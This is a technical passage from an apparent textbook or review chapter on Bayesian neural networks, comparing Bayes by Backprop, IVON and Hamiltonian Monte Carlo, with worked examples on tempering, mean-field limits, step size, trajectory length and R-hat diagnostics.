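The expected error is awkward to differentiate because it is an average over q, which changes with s. The reparameterisation trick solves this by writing w as μ + sε, where ε is drawn from a fixed distribution. The derivative of the average is then the average of the derivatives, so one draw of ε gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

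In the one-weight model with n observations of y at x = 1, the derivative of the squared-error term with respect to w is n(w − y)/σ². Multiplying this by ε and averaging gives ns/σ², which pushes the spread s down. The KL term contributes s − 1/s, which pushes s up when s is below 1. The two balance at s² = 1/(1 + n/σ²), which is the exact posterior variance. Bayes by Backprop therefore passes the one-weight test that dropout failed, as expected, since a normal distribution can match a normal posterior exactly when there is only one weight.

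### Priors and starting spreads

Blundell and colleagues got their best results from a prior that mixes two normal distributions centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow. The narrow one holds most weights near zero, and the wide one lets a few grow large. On handwritten digits, a network with two layers of 1,200 units had a test error of 2.04% with a plain normal prior and 1.32% with the mixture, against 1.36% for dropout. With the mixture prior, the KL term has no closed form, so the loss uses log q(w) − log p(w) at the sampled weights.

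The term "scale mixture" does not specify the prior's standard deviations, and sources use very different values. Blundell and colleagues searched between about 0.0003 and 0.0025 for the narrow component, whereas the introductory *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives defaults of 0.1 and 1.5 for the two components. Blundell and colleagues also tried learning the prior's parameters by gradient descent, but got worse results. They attribute this to the few prior parameters adapting much faster than the many weight parameters, so that the prior fits the poor initial weights and then keeps the weights near them.

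The form of the prior seems to matter less when the inference is good. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to classify film reviews and got accuracies of 86.6% with a normal prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two normals and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. The mixture's big advantage in Bayes by Backprop may therefore come more from how it interacts with the mean-field approximation than from its merits as a prior, though the two experiments used different tasks and networks.

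*Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Trippe and Turner, 2018) follows Blundell and colleagues in starting s at 0.0001, because that gave better results in practice. At that value, ρ is −9.2 and each weight adds about 8.7 to the KL term, which training reduces only gradually. Adam, the most common optimiser, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a learning rate of 0.001, ρ needs about 7,000 steps to reach −2.25, where s is 0.1. A shorter run gives a narrow band that reflects the starting value rather than the data. Plotting the average s during training and continuing until it levels off avoids this.

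### Reducing the noise in the gradients

Every example in a batch normally shares one draw of the weights. Their errors therefore move together, and a larger batch does not average the weight noise away. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, put this in a formula. If L is one example's log-likelihood and B is the batch size, the variance of the estimated log-likelihood is proportional to

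Var(L)/B + (1 − 1/B) Cov(L, L′)

where L′ is another example in the same batch. The first term shrinks as the batch grows, but the second does not.

Their remedy is to sample the input to each unit instead of the weights. A unit that receives activations aᵢ through independent normal weights has a normal input with mean Σ aᵢμᵢ and variance Σ aᵢ²sᵢ². Each example gets its own draw, so the covariance between examples is zero. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, this takes 1,000 random numbers per example, while sampling a separate set of weights for each example would take a million.

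That trick is exact only for fully connected layers. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that also works for convolutional and recurrent layers. The method draws one set of weight perturbations for the batch, then multiplies it by a different random pattern of plus and minus signs for each example. A normal perturbation is symmetric around zero, so flipping its sign leaves its distribution unchanged and the gradients remain unbiased. In every network Wen and colleagues tried, the gradient variance fell in inverse proportion to the batch size, as it would if each example had fully independent weights. An update takes about twice as much computation as one that uses the same perturbations for every example.

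Averaging over several weight sets per step also helps, and Blundell and colleagues tried one, two, five and ten. For plotting whole curves, it is best to go back to drawing complete weight sets, for the same reason that dropout needs one mask for all inputs.

### The weight on the KL term

The likelihood term sums over all N training points, but a batch contains only some of them, so the KL term has to be scaled down to match. If the code averages the squared error over the batch, the KL term needs a factor of 1/N. Blundell and colleagues also tried dividing the KL term over the batches in an epoch, with half on the first batch, a quarter on the second and so on, and found that this worked well.

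In regression, the Gaussian log-likelihood divides the squared error by 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance. Code that adds KL/N to a plain mean squared error omits this factor, which fixes the noise variance at 0.5, whatever the real noise is. For outcomes scaled to unit variance, this treats half of their variation as noise.

Many people put a further weight λ below 1 on the KL term because it improves predictions. This practice, called tempering, makes the posterior narrower. If the noise variance σ² is constant, dividing the whole loss by λ gives the ordinary loss for a noise variance of λσ². In the one-weight model with ten observations, λ = 0.1 gives a posterior variance of 0.0025, which would be correct for a hundred observations. The correct value for ten is 0.024.

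*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists the weights that published variational papers had put on the KL term, which ranged from 1/2 down to 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues also sampled from the posteriors of an image classifier and a film-review classifier, each raised to the power 1/T. T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, and a lower T gives a "cold" posterior, equivalent to counting every observation 1/T times and narrowing the prior. The image classifier did best at T well below 0.1, and the text classifier at T between 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, both did worse than networks with ordinary training. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1, and asked why anyone should seek more accurate approximations if the true posterior predicts poorly.

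Izmailov and colleagues disagreed. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same text classifier and found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures they tried, and also beat an ensemble of separately trained networks. They then reran Wenzel and colleagues' code and traced the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds randomly shifted or flipped copies of the training images. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Augmented copies carry some extra information, so counting the data more than once is arguably reasonable when augmentation is used. Cooling also made predictions more robust to corrupted test images.

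Izmailov and colleagues make the stronger case for exact posteriors, at least on those tasks, though *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still reports that cooled posteriors often predict better. It also distinguishes cooling from KL weighting, which papers tend to conflate. Both overcount the data, but cooling also narrows the prior, so the difference is large where there are no data. With n = 0 in the one-weight model, the variance is T after cooling and stays at 1 under any KL weight.

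Both sides ran their experiments by sampling the posterior, so the results don't settle the question for Bayes by Backprop, whose mean-field Gaussian may need a low KL weight for separate reasons. For regression, the sensible default is λ = 1 with a carefully estimated σ². Anyone who uses a lower weight should report it, because it directly narrows the epistemic band.

### What independence loses on a straight line

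The regression evidence in Blundell and colleagues' paper is one plot of a noisy, wiggly curve. Outside the range of the data, the Bayes by Backprop band widens while an ordinary network's band stays narrow. Such a plot can't show whether the band is as wide as it should be, but the line model allows that check because its posterior is known exactly.

The model is f(x) = a + bx, with one observation at x = 1 and another at x = 2. The inverse covariance matrix of the posterior, also called the precision matrix, has 9 and 21 on its diagonal and 12 off it. Let q give a and b independent normal distributions with variances v₁ and v₂. Leaving out constants, the KL divergence from the posterior is

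½ (9v₁ + 21v₂ − log v₁ − log v₂)

once the means match the exact ones, as they do at the optimum. The off-diagonal 12 has dropped out because q has no covariance for it to multiply. The minimum is at v₁ = 1/9 and v₂ = 1/21, so each variance is one over the diagonal entry of the precision matrix. The predictive variances are then

exact: 0.467 − 0.533x + 0.2x²

mean-field: 0.111 + 0.048x²

| x | Exact | Mean-field | Mean-field, KL weight 0.1 |
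|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.33 | 0.30 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 1 (data) | 0.133 | 0.159 | 0.017 |
| 2 (data) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 0.87 | 0.092 |

The mean-field band is slightly too wide at the data and far too narrow away from them. At x = −2 its variance is nearly eight times too small. The band is also symmetric around x = 0, which has no special meaning in these data, so its variance is the same at x = 2, where there is an observation, as at x = −2, where there is none.

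The cause is the lost correlation between a and b, which is −0.87 in the exact posterior. That correlation cancels most of the variance near the data and increases the variance at negative x. A q that treats a and b as independent can do neither. Keeping the correct variances of a and b but dropping the covariance would give a variance of 0.667 at x = 1, five times too much. The KL divergence from q to the posterior heavily penalises probability where the posterior has almost none, so the optimum instead shrinks each parameter's variance to what it would be if the other parameter were held fixed.

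For this line, measuring x from 1.5, the middle of the data, makes the off-diagonal entry zero and mean-field exact (for a prior that places N(0, 1) on the height at 1.5). This is a good reason to centre the inputs before training. Hidden activations are harder to centre because they depend on uncertain weights. Tempering makes the underestimate of variance worse. With a KL weight of 0.1, the variance at x = −2 is about 70 times too small.

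### Pruned units and very wide networks

Trippe and Turner trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units on the Boston Housing dataset, which has 506 records and 13 inputs. Training effectively switched off 39 of the units. Each had an outgoing weight whose posterior was concentrated near zero and incoming weights whose posteriors exactly matched the prior.

The loss favors pinning a unit's outgoing weight at zero because the unit's 13 incoming weights and its bias then have no effect on the output, so they can return to the prior, where their KL term is zero. The only remaining KL term is that of the outgoing weight, which is about 2.5 if its standard deviation is 0.05. When data are scarce, a true posterior would instead remain very wide for most outgoing weights.

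Trippe and Turner generated data from a network drawn from the prior, so the model was exactly right, and started q at the true weights. Units still switched off, so bad optimisation was not the cause. Fewer switched off as the dataset grew from 5 to 100 points. The sampled functions became a few steps, one for each surviving unit.

Trippe and Turner also compared three normal approximations of increasing flexibility on six regression datasets. The simplest gives all the weights a fixed spread, chosen on validation data, and cannot prune units. On the yacht dataset its test log-likelihood was −0.70, against −1.00 for a mean-field Gaussian with learned spreads and −2.26 for a Gaussian with full covariance within each layer. Mean-field did best on one dataset, and the full-covariance version could not use the local reparameterisation trick, so noisier gradients may explain part of its poor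 results. Trippe and Turner consider pruning a defect, but Blundell and colleagues had presented something similar as a benefit, since deleting 95% of the weights in their digit classifier raised its error only from 1.24% to 1.29%. Anyone training such a network should count the active units, because the pruned ones add nothing to the epistemic variance.

Widening the network can make the fit worse. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function such as tanh, the best possible mean-field posterior gives the same predictions as the prior once the network is wide enough. For one hidden layer the proof is short:

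- The best q must have at least as high an ELBO as the prior itself, which is also a mean-field Gaussian. This limits its KL term to a constant that does not depend on the width H.
- The KL term includes half the sum of the squared means, so the means are limited too.
- An odd function of a symmetric random input averages to zero. The average output can therefore move away from zero only through those limited means, and since the model scales the output layer by 1/√H, the whole effect is at most a constant times KL/√H.

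As a network gets wider, its average prediction under the mean-field approximation returns to the prior's, and so does its variance. The exact posterior instead converges to a Gaussian process that fits the data. Coker and colleagues trained on two observations, −1 and +1. Above a width of about 1,000, the mean-field prediction stayed within roughly 0.01 of the prior's average, which is zero.

The guaranteed bounds are too loose to be informative about networks of ordinary width, and an output bias can still learn the average of the outcomes. The theorem also doesn't extend to ReLU, for which Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that even a very wide mean-field network can model. Their ReLU networks still fitted every dataset worse as width increased. They suggest that a KL weight below 1 may help by undoing this excess regularisation, which would explain why variational papers use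 such weights even if the exact posterior needs no tempering.

### Does depth make mean-field good enough?

Most of the problems so far came from shallow models. In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue that deep networks don't need correlated weights, because correlation between weights matters only through its effect on the function, and stacking layers can create that effect. For example, suppose the line model has a single hidden unit h = v₁ + v₂x and output uh, with u, v₁ and v₂ all independent. The intercept is now uv₁ and the slope is uv₂. Both contain u, so their covariance is Var(u) times the product of the means of v₁ and v₂. When those means have opposite signs, the covariance is negative, which restores the correlation that mean-field lost on the plain line.

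Farquhar and colleagues proved that in a linear network with three layers of weights, every pair of entries in the product of the weight matrices can be correlated. They also proved that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any predictive distribution as closely as desired. To check real posteriors, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of about 1,000 weights that classified a toy two-class dataset, then fitted one normal distribution with full covariance and one without. The gap between the two fits was large in shallow networks and almost vanished in deeper ones.

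The proof shows that a good mean-field posterior exists, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it. Matching the target closely may need great width and very small weight variances, both of which could make the ELBO low. Coker and colleagues prove that, for wide tanh networks of any depth, the mean-field distribution with the highest ELBO ignores the data, even if better ones exist. The sampling experiment covered only a single peak of the posterior on a classification task. Izmailov and colleagues later compared predictions directly on a 20-layer image classifier and found that a deep ensemble matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than mean-field variational inference did.

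Foong and colleagues proved that the mean-field approximation is limited in what it can represent in networks with one hidden layer. Greater depth removes this limit, but it does not guarantee that training finds a good approximation for a particular network.

### Variational training at large scale

In the years after 2015 Bayes by Backprop did not keep pace with the growth of neural networks. The strongest recent answer is an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), from Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. IVON fits the same mean-field Gaussian, but it does not train a separate spread parameter by gradient descent. At each step it draws weights w from q, computes the usual gradient ĝ of the average loss, and estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight as

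ĥ = ĝ (w − μ) / s²

It keeps a running average h of these estimates and sets

s = 1/√(N(h + δ))

where δ is the weight decay, which plays the role of the prior. For the line model, N(h + δ) would settle at 9 for the intercept and 21 for the slope, the diagonal of the precision matrix. IVON therefore aims at the same optimum as Bayes by Backprop and inherits the same missing correlation. What it improves is the optimisation.

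The improvement is considerable. Shen and colleagues trained a 773-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 from scratch and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) of 12.6, against 13.0 for AdamW, a variant of Adam and a standard optimiser. The computation needed was nearly the same, and *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) puts the small remaining difference down to drawing the weights. A direct comparison on small photographs included all the main candidates:

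| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (SGD) | 91.9% | 0.288 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 |

Bayes by Backprop was no better than ordinary training, but IVON, a better optimiser for the same family of distributions, clearly was. Shen and colleagues also report that a combination of several IVON runs won a 2021 competition that scored methods on how closely they matched the predictions of long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs. This is evidence that a mixture of Gaussians, rather than a single one, can approximate those predictions well. IVON does not work well with batch normalisation.

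Nearly all of these results are for classification and language. Epistemic uncertainty matters most in small regression problems, where the evidence is less encouraging. N in the formula for s is an adjustable setting, and *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) recommends setting it much larger than the dataset when data are few, because this stabilises training. Raising N in this way is a form of tempering, so it narrows the band. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, ran IVON on a network of 83 weights with 200 training points. Even with the best of 160 settings, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds. When it converged, it could fit better than the rival, with a best training loss of −0.31 against −0.16. Anyone using IVON on a problem of this size should run several seeds and check that N equals the number of training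 points before trusting the width of the band.

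## How to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and how to tell whether it has worked

Dropout and Bayes by Backprop fix the shape of the approximate posterior before training, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws many sets of weights without assuming a shape. Over a long run, it visits each region of weight space in proportion to the region's posterior probability. On the line model, it therefore recovers the correlation between intercept and slope that the mean-field Gaussian lost. It needs far more computation than the other two methods, and the user has to judge whether the run was long enough.

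Physicists devised Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in 1987 for simulations in particle physics, and Neal's work on neural networks brought it into statistics. The fullest account of how it works is Neal's handbook chapter, *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2011).

### Why a random walk takes too long

The ratio of the posterior densities at two weight sets is easy to compute, because the intractable p(D) cancels. The simplest sampler, random-walk Metropolis, uses only such ratios. It proposes a small random change to all the weights and accepts the change if the density rises. If the density falls, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old one. After a rejection, it records the current weights again as the next sample.

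Random-walk Metropolis, which proposes random changes to the weights, gives correct samples in the long run. It is slow because a posterior is usually narrow in some directions and wide in others. The changes must be about as small as the posterior's width in its narrowest direction, or the sampler rejects nearly all of them. Because their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the distance covered grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Crossing a posterior 100 times wider in one direction than in another therefore takes something like 100² = 10,000 accepted steps, whereas a sampler that kept moving the same way would need about 100.

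Neal compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a random walk on a normal distribution with 100 independent variables, whose standard deviations ran from 0.01 to 1.00. Each Hamiltonian iteration used 150 leapfrog steps, and each random-walk iteration used 150 updates. After 1,000 iterations, the error in the estimated means was roughly ten times smaller for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, except for the few variables with the smallest standard deviations. The gap widens as the number of weights, d, grows. If extra weights behave like independent copies of the existing ones, the computation for a nearly independent sample grows as d² for the random walk and as d^(5/4) for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Going from 100 weights to 10,000 then multiplies the computation by 10,000 for the random walk and by about 320 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The weights of a real network are not independent copies, so these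 rates are only a rough guide.

### One iteration

The method treats the weights as the position of a particle and gives the particle a momentum m, with one component per weight. The momentum has no meaning for the network. It exists to keep the particle moving in one direction. The total energy is

H(w, m) = U(w) + ½ Σ mⱼ², where U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

U is the height of the surface the particle slides on, and low ground has high posterior probability. For regression with Gaussian noise, U is the ordinary training loss: squared errors divided by 2σ², plus weight decay. One iteration goes like this:

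1. Draw a new momentum for every weight from N(0, 1).
2. Simulate the motion with a number of leapfrog steps of size Δ. Each step is a half-update of the momentum, m − (Δ/2)∇U(w), then a full update of the position, w + Δm, then another half-update of the momentum using the gradient at the new position.
3. Compare the energy at the end with the energy at the start. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise record the old weights again.

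The gradient at the end of one leapfrog step is reused at the start of the next, so each step requires computing only one gradient over the whole training set.

The one-weight model with a single observation has a posterior with mean 1.6 and precision 5, so U(w) = 2.5(w − 1.6)² up to a constant, and its gradient is 5(w − 1.6). Start at w = 1.0 with momentum 0.5 and Δ = 0.2. The gradient is −3, so the first half-update raises the momentum to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The weight moves to 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.16. There the gradient is −2.2, and the second half-update brings the momentum to 1.02. The energy was 0.9 + 0.125 = 1.025 and is now 0.484 + 0.520 = 1.004. It has fallen, so the sampler would accept this move with certainty. Further steps from the same start give:

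| Leapfrog steps | Weight | Momentum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.025 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.004 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.38 | 0.981 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 1.16 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 0.70 | 1.019 |
| 6 | 2.24 | 0.10 | 1.031 |
| 7 | 2.20 | −0.52 | 1.024 |

An exact simulation would keep the energy constant. In the leapfrog simulation, the energy varies between 0.98 and 1.03 but does not drift away. After six steps the weight has moved nearly three posterior standard deviations, and the sampler would still accept the move with probability 0.994.

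The sampler must draw a new momentum at each iteration, because otherwise the energy would stay near 1.025 and the weight could never leave the interval from about 0.96 to 2.24.

### Why the samples come from the posterior

The density exp(−H) is the posterior multiplied by a normal distribution for the momentum. If a sampler draws from this joint density and discards the momentum, it has drawn from the posterior. Redrawing the momentum preserves the joint density. The argument for the simulated motion relies on two properties of the leapfrog rule. The rule is reversible, so flipping the momentum and running the same number of steps returns the particle to its start. It also preserves volume, so it maps a small region A to a region B of the same size.

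Suppose the energy is H_A in the first region and H_B in the second. The rate of moves from A to B is then proportional to

exp(−H_A) × min(1, exp(H_A − H_B)) = min(exp(−H_A), exp(−H_B))

The right-hand side is the same with A and B swapped, so moves from A to B are as frequent as moves from B to A, and the chain keeps the posterior distribution once it has reached it. This holds for any step size at which the arithmetic is accurate. A larger step makes the sampler reject more often, but the accepted and repeated weights together still follow the posterior in the limit. A sampler without the accept test loses this property.

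The chain must also be able to reach every region, which the random momentum normally ensures. Neal points out an exception. In the one-weight model the exact motion has period 2π/√5 = 2.81, so a trajectory of exactly that length always ends where it began.

### Step size and acceptance rate

In the one-weight model, steps larger than 2/√5, or about 0.89, are unstable. This limit is twice the posterior standard deviation. With Δ = 1 and the same start as before, the energy rises from 1.025 to 6.0 after one step and 40.4 after two. With several weights, the limit is twice the standard deviation in the posterior's narrowest direction. The line model's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.19 in its narrowest direction and 0.79 in its widest, so the limit is about 0.38 in every direction. In the one-weight model, the limit drops from 0.89 with one observation to 0.10 with a hundred.

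Energy errors add up over the weights, so a large network needs steps well below the stability limit. Neal's analysis puts the most efficient acceptance rate at 65% for a smooth posterior in many dimensions, and later work widens this to between 60% and 90%. Izmailov and colleagues tried four step sizes on a 20-layer image classifier, for 50 iterations each. They computed acceptance probabilities but did not reject any proposals, so the runs show the effect of uncorrected energy error. The average acceptance probability was 72.2% at a step size of Δ = 0.00001, 46.3% at 0.00005, 22.2% at 0.0001 and 12.5% at 0.0005. The test log-likelihood was −0.331 at the smallest step, −0.341 at the two middle ones and −0.895 at the largest.

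The acceptance rate can be excellent while the answer is badly wrong, because the sampler may have missed a narrow region of the posterior. The stability limit on the step size may differ between regions, and a preliminary run in a wide region will suggest a step that is too large for a narrow one. Neal explains that the sampler may then never enter the narrow region. If it did, it would reject almost every proposal and stay there for a very long time, so its visits must be extremely rare for it to spend the right share of its time there in the long run. Drawing the step size at random for each trajectory helps, because an occasional small step allows entry. Rerunning with half the step size is a simple further check.

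The step size can differ between weights. For Bayesian networks, Neal set the step size for the weights entering a hidden unit according to the scale of the weights leaving it, because large outgoing weights make the output sensitive to the incoming ones.

If the noise variance or the prior scale is unknown, Neal advises keeping it fixed while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo updates the weights, then drawing it directly from its conditional distribution. Neal uses an example to show why the weights and a prior scale move slowly together. If a prior variance that governs 1,000 weights can plausibly vary by a factor of four, the energy ranges over 693 units, with a standard deviation of about 200, but a fresh momentum changes it by only about 11 per iteration. Reaching an independent value would take around 320 iterations, and updating the scale by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as well would not reduce that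 number.

### Trajectory length

A trajectory that is too short turns the method back into a random walk. One that is too long turns round and wastes gradients on the way back. For a normal posterior there is an ideal length. The exact motion in the one-weight model is

w(t) − 1.6 = (w(0) − 1.6) cos(√5 t) + (m/√5) sin(√5 t)

After a quarter of a period the cosine is zero and the sine is one, so w = 1.6 + m/√5. This does not depend on the starting weight and is an independent draw from N(1.6, 1/5). A quarter-period here lasts 0.70 (π/2 times the posterior standard deviation), or between three and four steps of 0.2.

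The posterior standard deviation of a network's weights is unknown before sampling, so Izmailov and colleagues substitute the prior's:

trajectory length = (π/2) × prior standard deviation

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* sets the trajectory length to π/2 times the prior standard deviation, which it uses in place of the unknown posterior standard deviation. In its regression test, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and a step size of 0.00001, this gives 15,708 leapfrog steps per iteration. The paper supports the substitution with measurements from its two large classifiers, where most weights had posterior standard deviations close to the prior's because the data barely constrain any one weight of a big network. Longer trajectories also improved accuracy and log-likelihood.

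The rule is less safe in small models with informative data. In the one-weight model the prior standard deviation is 1, so the rule gives a length of 1.57, more than half a period. Each sample then lands near the mirror image of the previous one on the other side of the mean, with a correlation of −0.93. A hundred samples estimate the posterior mean extremely well because the errors cancel, but they estimate the posterior variance, which epistemic uncertainty depends on, only about as well as seven independent samples would.

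A fixed trajectory length can also cause poor sampling of some variables. In Neal's 100-variable example, 150 leapfrog steps of size 0.013 took variables with standard deviations near 0.31 through nearly a full cycle and those near 0.62 through half a cycle, so their absolute values hardly changed from one sample to the next. Randomly varying the step size by up to 20% in either direction fixed this. For a difficult problem, Neal suggests starting with 100 leapfrog steps and trying 1,000 if successive samples remain strongly correlated.

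The No-U-Turn Sampler (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) chooses the number of steps automatically. It builds on a simple rule, which is to continue while the particle is moving away from its starting point, or while (w − w_start) · m is positive. In the table above, that product turns negative at the seventh step. Stopping there would break reversibility, because a trajectory run backwards from the end point might stop somewhere else, and the samples would no longer follow the posterior. The sampler instead extends the path by 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, each time going forwards or backwards in time at random. It stops when the ends of any balanced section of the path begin to approach each other, then picks the next sample from the points it has visited, leaving out those that would break the balance between moves. Hoffman and Gelman's version also tunes the step size during the run, and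 it was at least as efficient as well-tuned standard Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

According to *Towards practical PDMP sampling* (2025), Hamiltonian Monte Carlo became the usual choice for general Bayesian work because the software package Stan built its sampler on the No-U-Turn method. Most people who sample a small Bayesian neural network today probably use this method, perhaps without having chosen it.

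### Choices in the network that affect sampling

ReLU units slow the sampler down. Their slope jumps when a unit switches on or off, and a leapfrog step in effect uses the average of the gradients at its two ends. On a smooth surface, the energy error of one step shrinks as Δ³, so halving the step size cuts the error by a factor of eight. In *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient*, Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024) proved that the error shrinks only in proportion to Δ when the path crosses one of these kinks, unless the crossing is near the middle of the step. They also proved that the sampler still has the correct distribution. They recommend an acceptance rate of 40% to 75% for ReLU networks.

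In their regression test, networks with 50 hidden units learned a cosine curve from 100 points. At an acceptance rate of about 75%, smooth sigmoid units were more than four times as efficient as ReLU units, with efficiency defined as the step size times the acceptance rate. The trajectory length was only 0.1 under N(0, 1) priors, about a sixteenth of what the π/2 rule would give. The factor of four therefore reflects how far the particle moves for a given amount of computation, not how many independent samples it produces. On a second task, predicting age from photographs of faces, acceptance averaged 55% for sigmoid networks and 22% for ReLU networks. The ReLU networks' average test error was about twice as high, but the difference disappeared when each network used its best setting. Izmailov and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU, a smooth curve of similar shape, and found that acceptance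 improved without harming the predictions.

Batch normalisation rescales each example's activations using the other examples in the batch, so the likelihood doesn't split into one factor per observation and the posterior no longer has a clear meaning. Izmailov and colleagues instead used a normalisation that treats each input separately. Much applied work keeps the usual layers. For example, the stress-prediction network of Pasparakis and colleagues has both ReLU units and batch normalisation.

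Estimating gradients from mini-batches removes the guarantee that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the correct distribution. Suppose 1,000 observations each contribute a gradient with a standard deviation of 1 for some weight. A random batch of 100 then estimates the total gradient with an error of about 95. With Δ = 0.01, each leapfrog step adds a random error of about 0.95 to the momentum, nearly as large as the momentum itself normally is. These errors add about 0.45 to the energy per step, or 45 over 100 steps, so an accept test on the full data would reject almost every proposal. Leaving out the test gives samples from the wrong distribution. Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argues that in general no subsampling scheme can keep the long coherent motion that makes the method efficient.

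*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (Dang, Quiroz and colleagues, 2017) partly avoids this problem by using one subsample for both the motion and the accept test throughout an iteration, so the particle conserves the same energy that the accept test uses. The method also needs corrections that reduce the noise in the subsampled estimates, and the paper examines how performance depends on their quality. For a regression dataset of a few thousand rows, computing the full gradient is fast enough that subsampling is unnecessary.

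### Burn-in, several chains and R-hat

A chain's early samples reflect the starting point the user chose more than the posterior, so users usually discard them as burn-in. Izmailov and colleagues chose the burn-in length by plotting accuracy and log-likelihood against the number of discarded iterations. Their film-review classifier showed no trend, so discarding ten would have been enough, while their image classifier improved slowly until about 50. They discarded 50 for both.

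Running several chains from different starting points is the main protection against a chain that gets stuck. Izmailov and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than one. But with a single chain, there are no others to compare it with. Their benchmark regression runs used one chain of 10 burn-in and 90 sampling iterations, so those results lack this check.

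R-hat turns the comparison between chains into a number. Take any quantity that each sample determines, such as the network's prediction at one input. With T samples per chain, let W be the average variance within the chains and B the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √(V/W), where V = W(T − 1)/T + B

If all the chains explore the same distribution, B is tiny and R-hat is close to 1. Suppose two chains of 100 samples each have a standard deviation of 0.1 at some input. If their means are 1.00 and 1.02, R-hat is about 1.005. If the means are 1.0 and 1.2, R-hat is 1.73, and the chains disagree. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) gives 1.01 as the current threshold, down from 1.1. Published values are not always on the same scale. Izmailov and colleagues define R-hat without the square root, so a value of 1.1 on their scale is at most about 1.05 on the usual one.

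The classic R-hat formula can miss disagreement between chains about epistemic uncertainty. Two chains with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5 get an R-hat of about 1, even though their uncertainty estimates differ tenfold. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) showed in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the classic version fails when the spread differs between chains or the distribution has heavy tails. Their replacement uses the ranks of the samples and also each sample's distance from the median, which exposes differences in spread. Anyone using an older implementation can compute the epistemic variance from each chain separately and compare the results.

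### Weights that disagree and predictions that agree

R-hat is usually very poor when computed on the weights themselves. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. A network with one layer of 50 tanh units has more than 10⁷⁹ equivalent weight settings for every function, and *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) describes how such symmetries give the posterior many matching peaks. Two chains will almost certainly settle around different peaks. In *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023), R-hat values were much worse for the weights of neural networks than for those of linear models on the same four datasets.

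A chain's failure to move between matching peaks of the posterior does not harm prediction, because those peaks give identical functions. *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (2023) reports weight-space R-hat values far above 1 even for chains that have reached equilibrium, and computes R-hat on test outputs instead. In *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023), one network had about 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ equivalent parameter settings, but the variety of sampled functions stopped growing after 1,274 samples, each from its own chain.

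Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for both the weights and the predictions. Most weights showed no sign of poor mixing, but some had very large R-hat values, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the image classifier's predicted probabilities and 98% of the film-review classifier's. They concluded that a single chain moves through connected regions that contain many different functions.

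Their regression test supports the same conclusion. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units generated 120 noisy observations in three clusters, and two chains of 100 iterations sampled the posterior of an identical network. The chains accepted 89 and 82 proposals. Both gave nearly the same mean and band, and the true curve lay within three standard deviations of the mean. Their analysis kept only accepted samples, omitting the repeats that the accept rule requires, which is a small departure at these acceptance rates. A bigger concern is that both chains began with weights drawn at a standard deviation of 0.005, when the prior's was 0.1. Chains that start so close together may agree because they explored the same neighbourhood, and a stricter test would have started them far apart.

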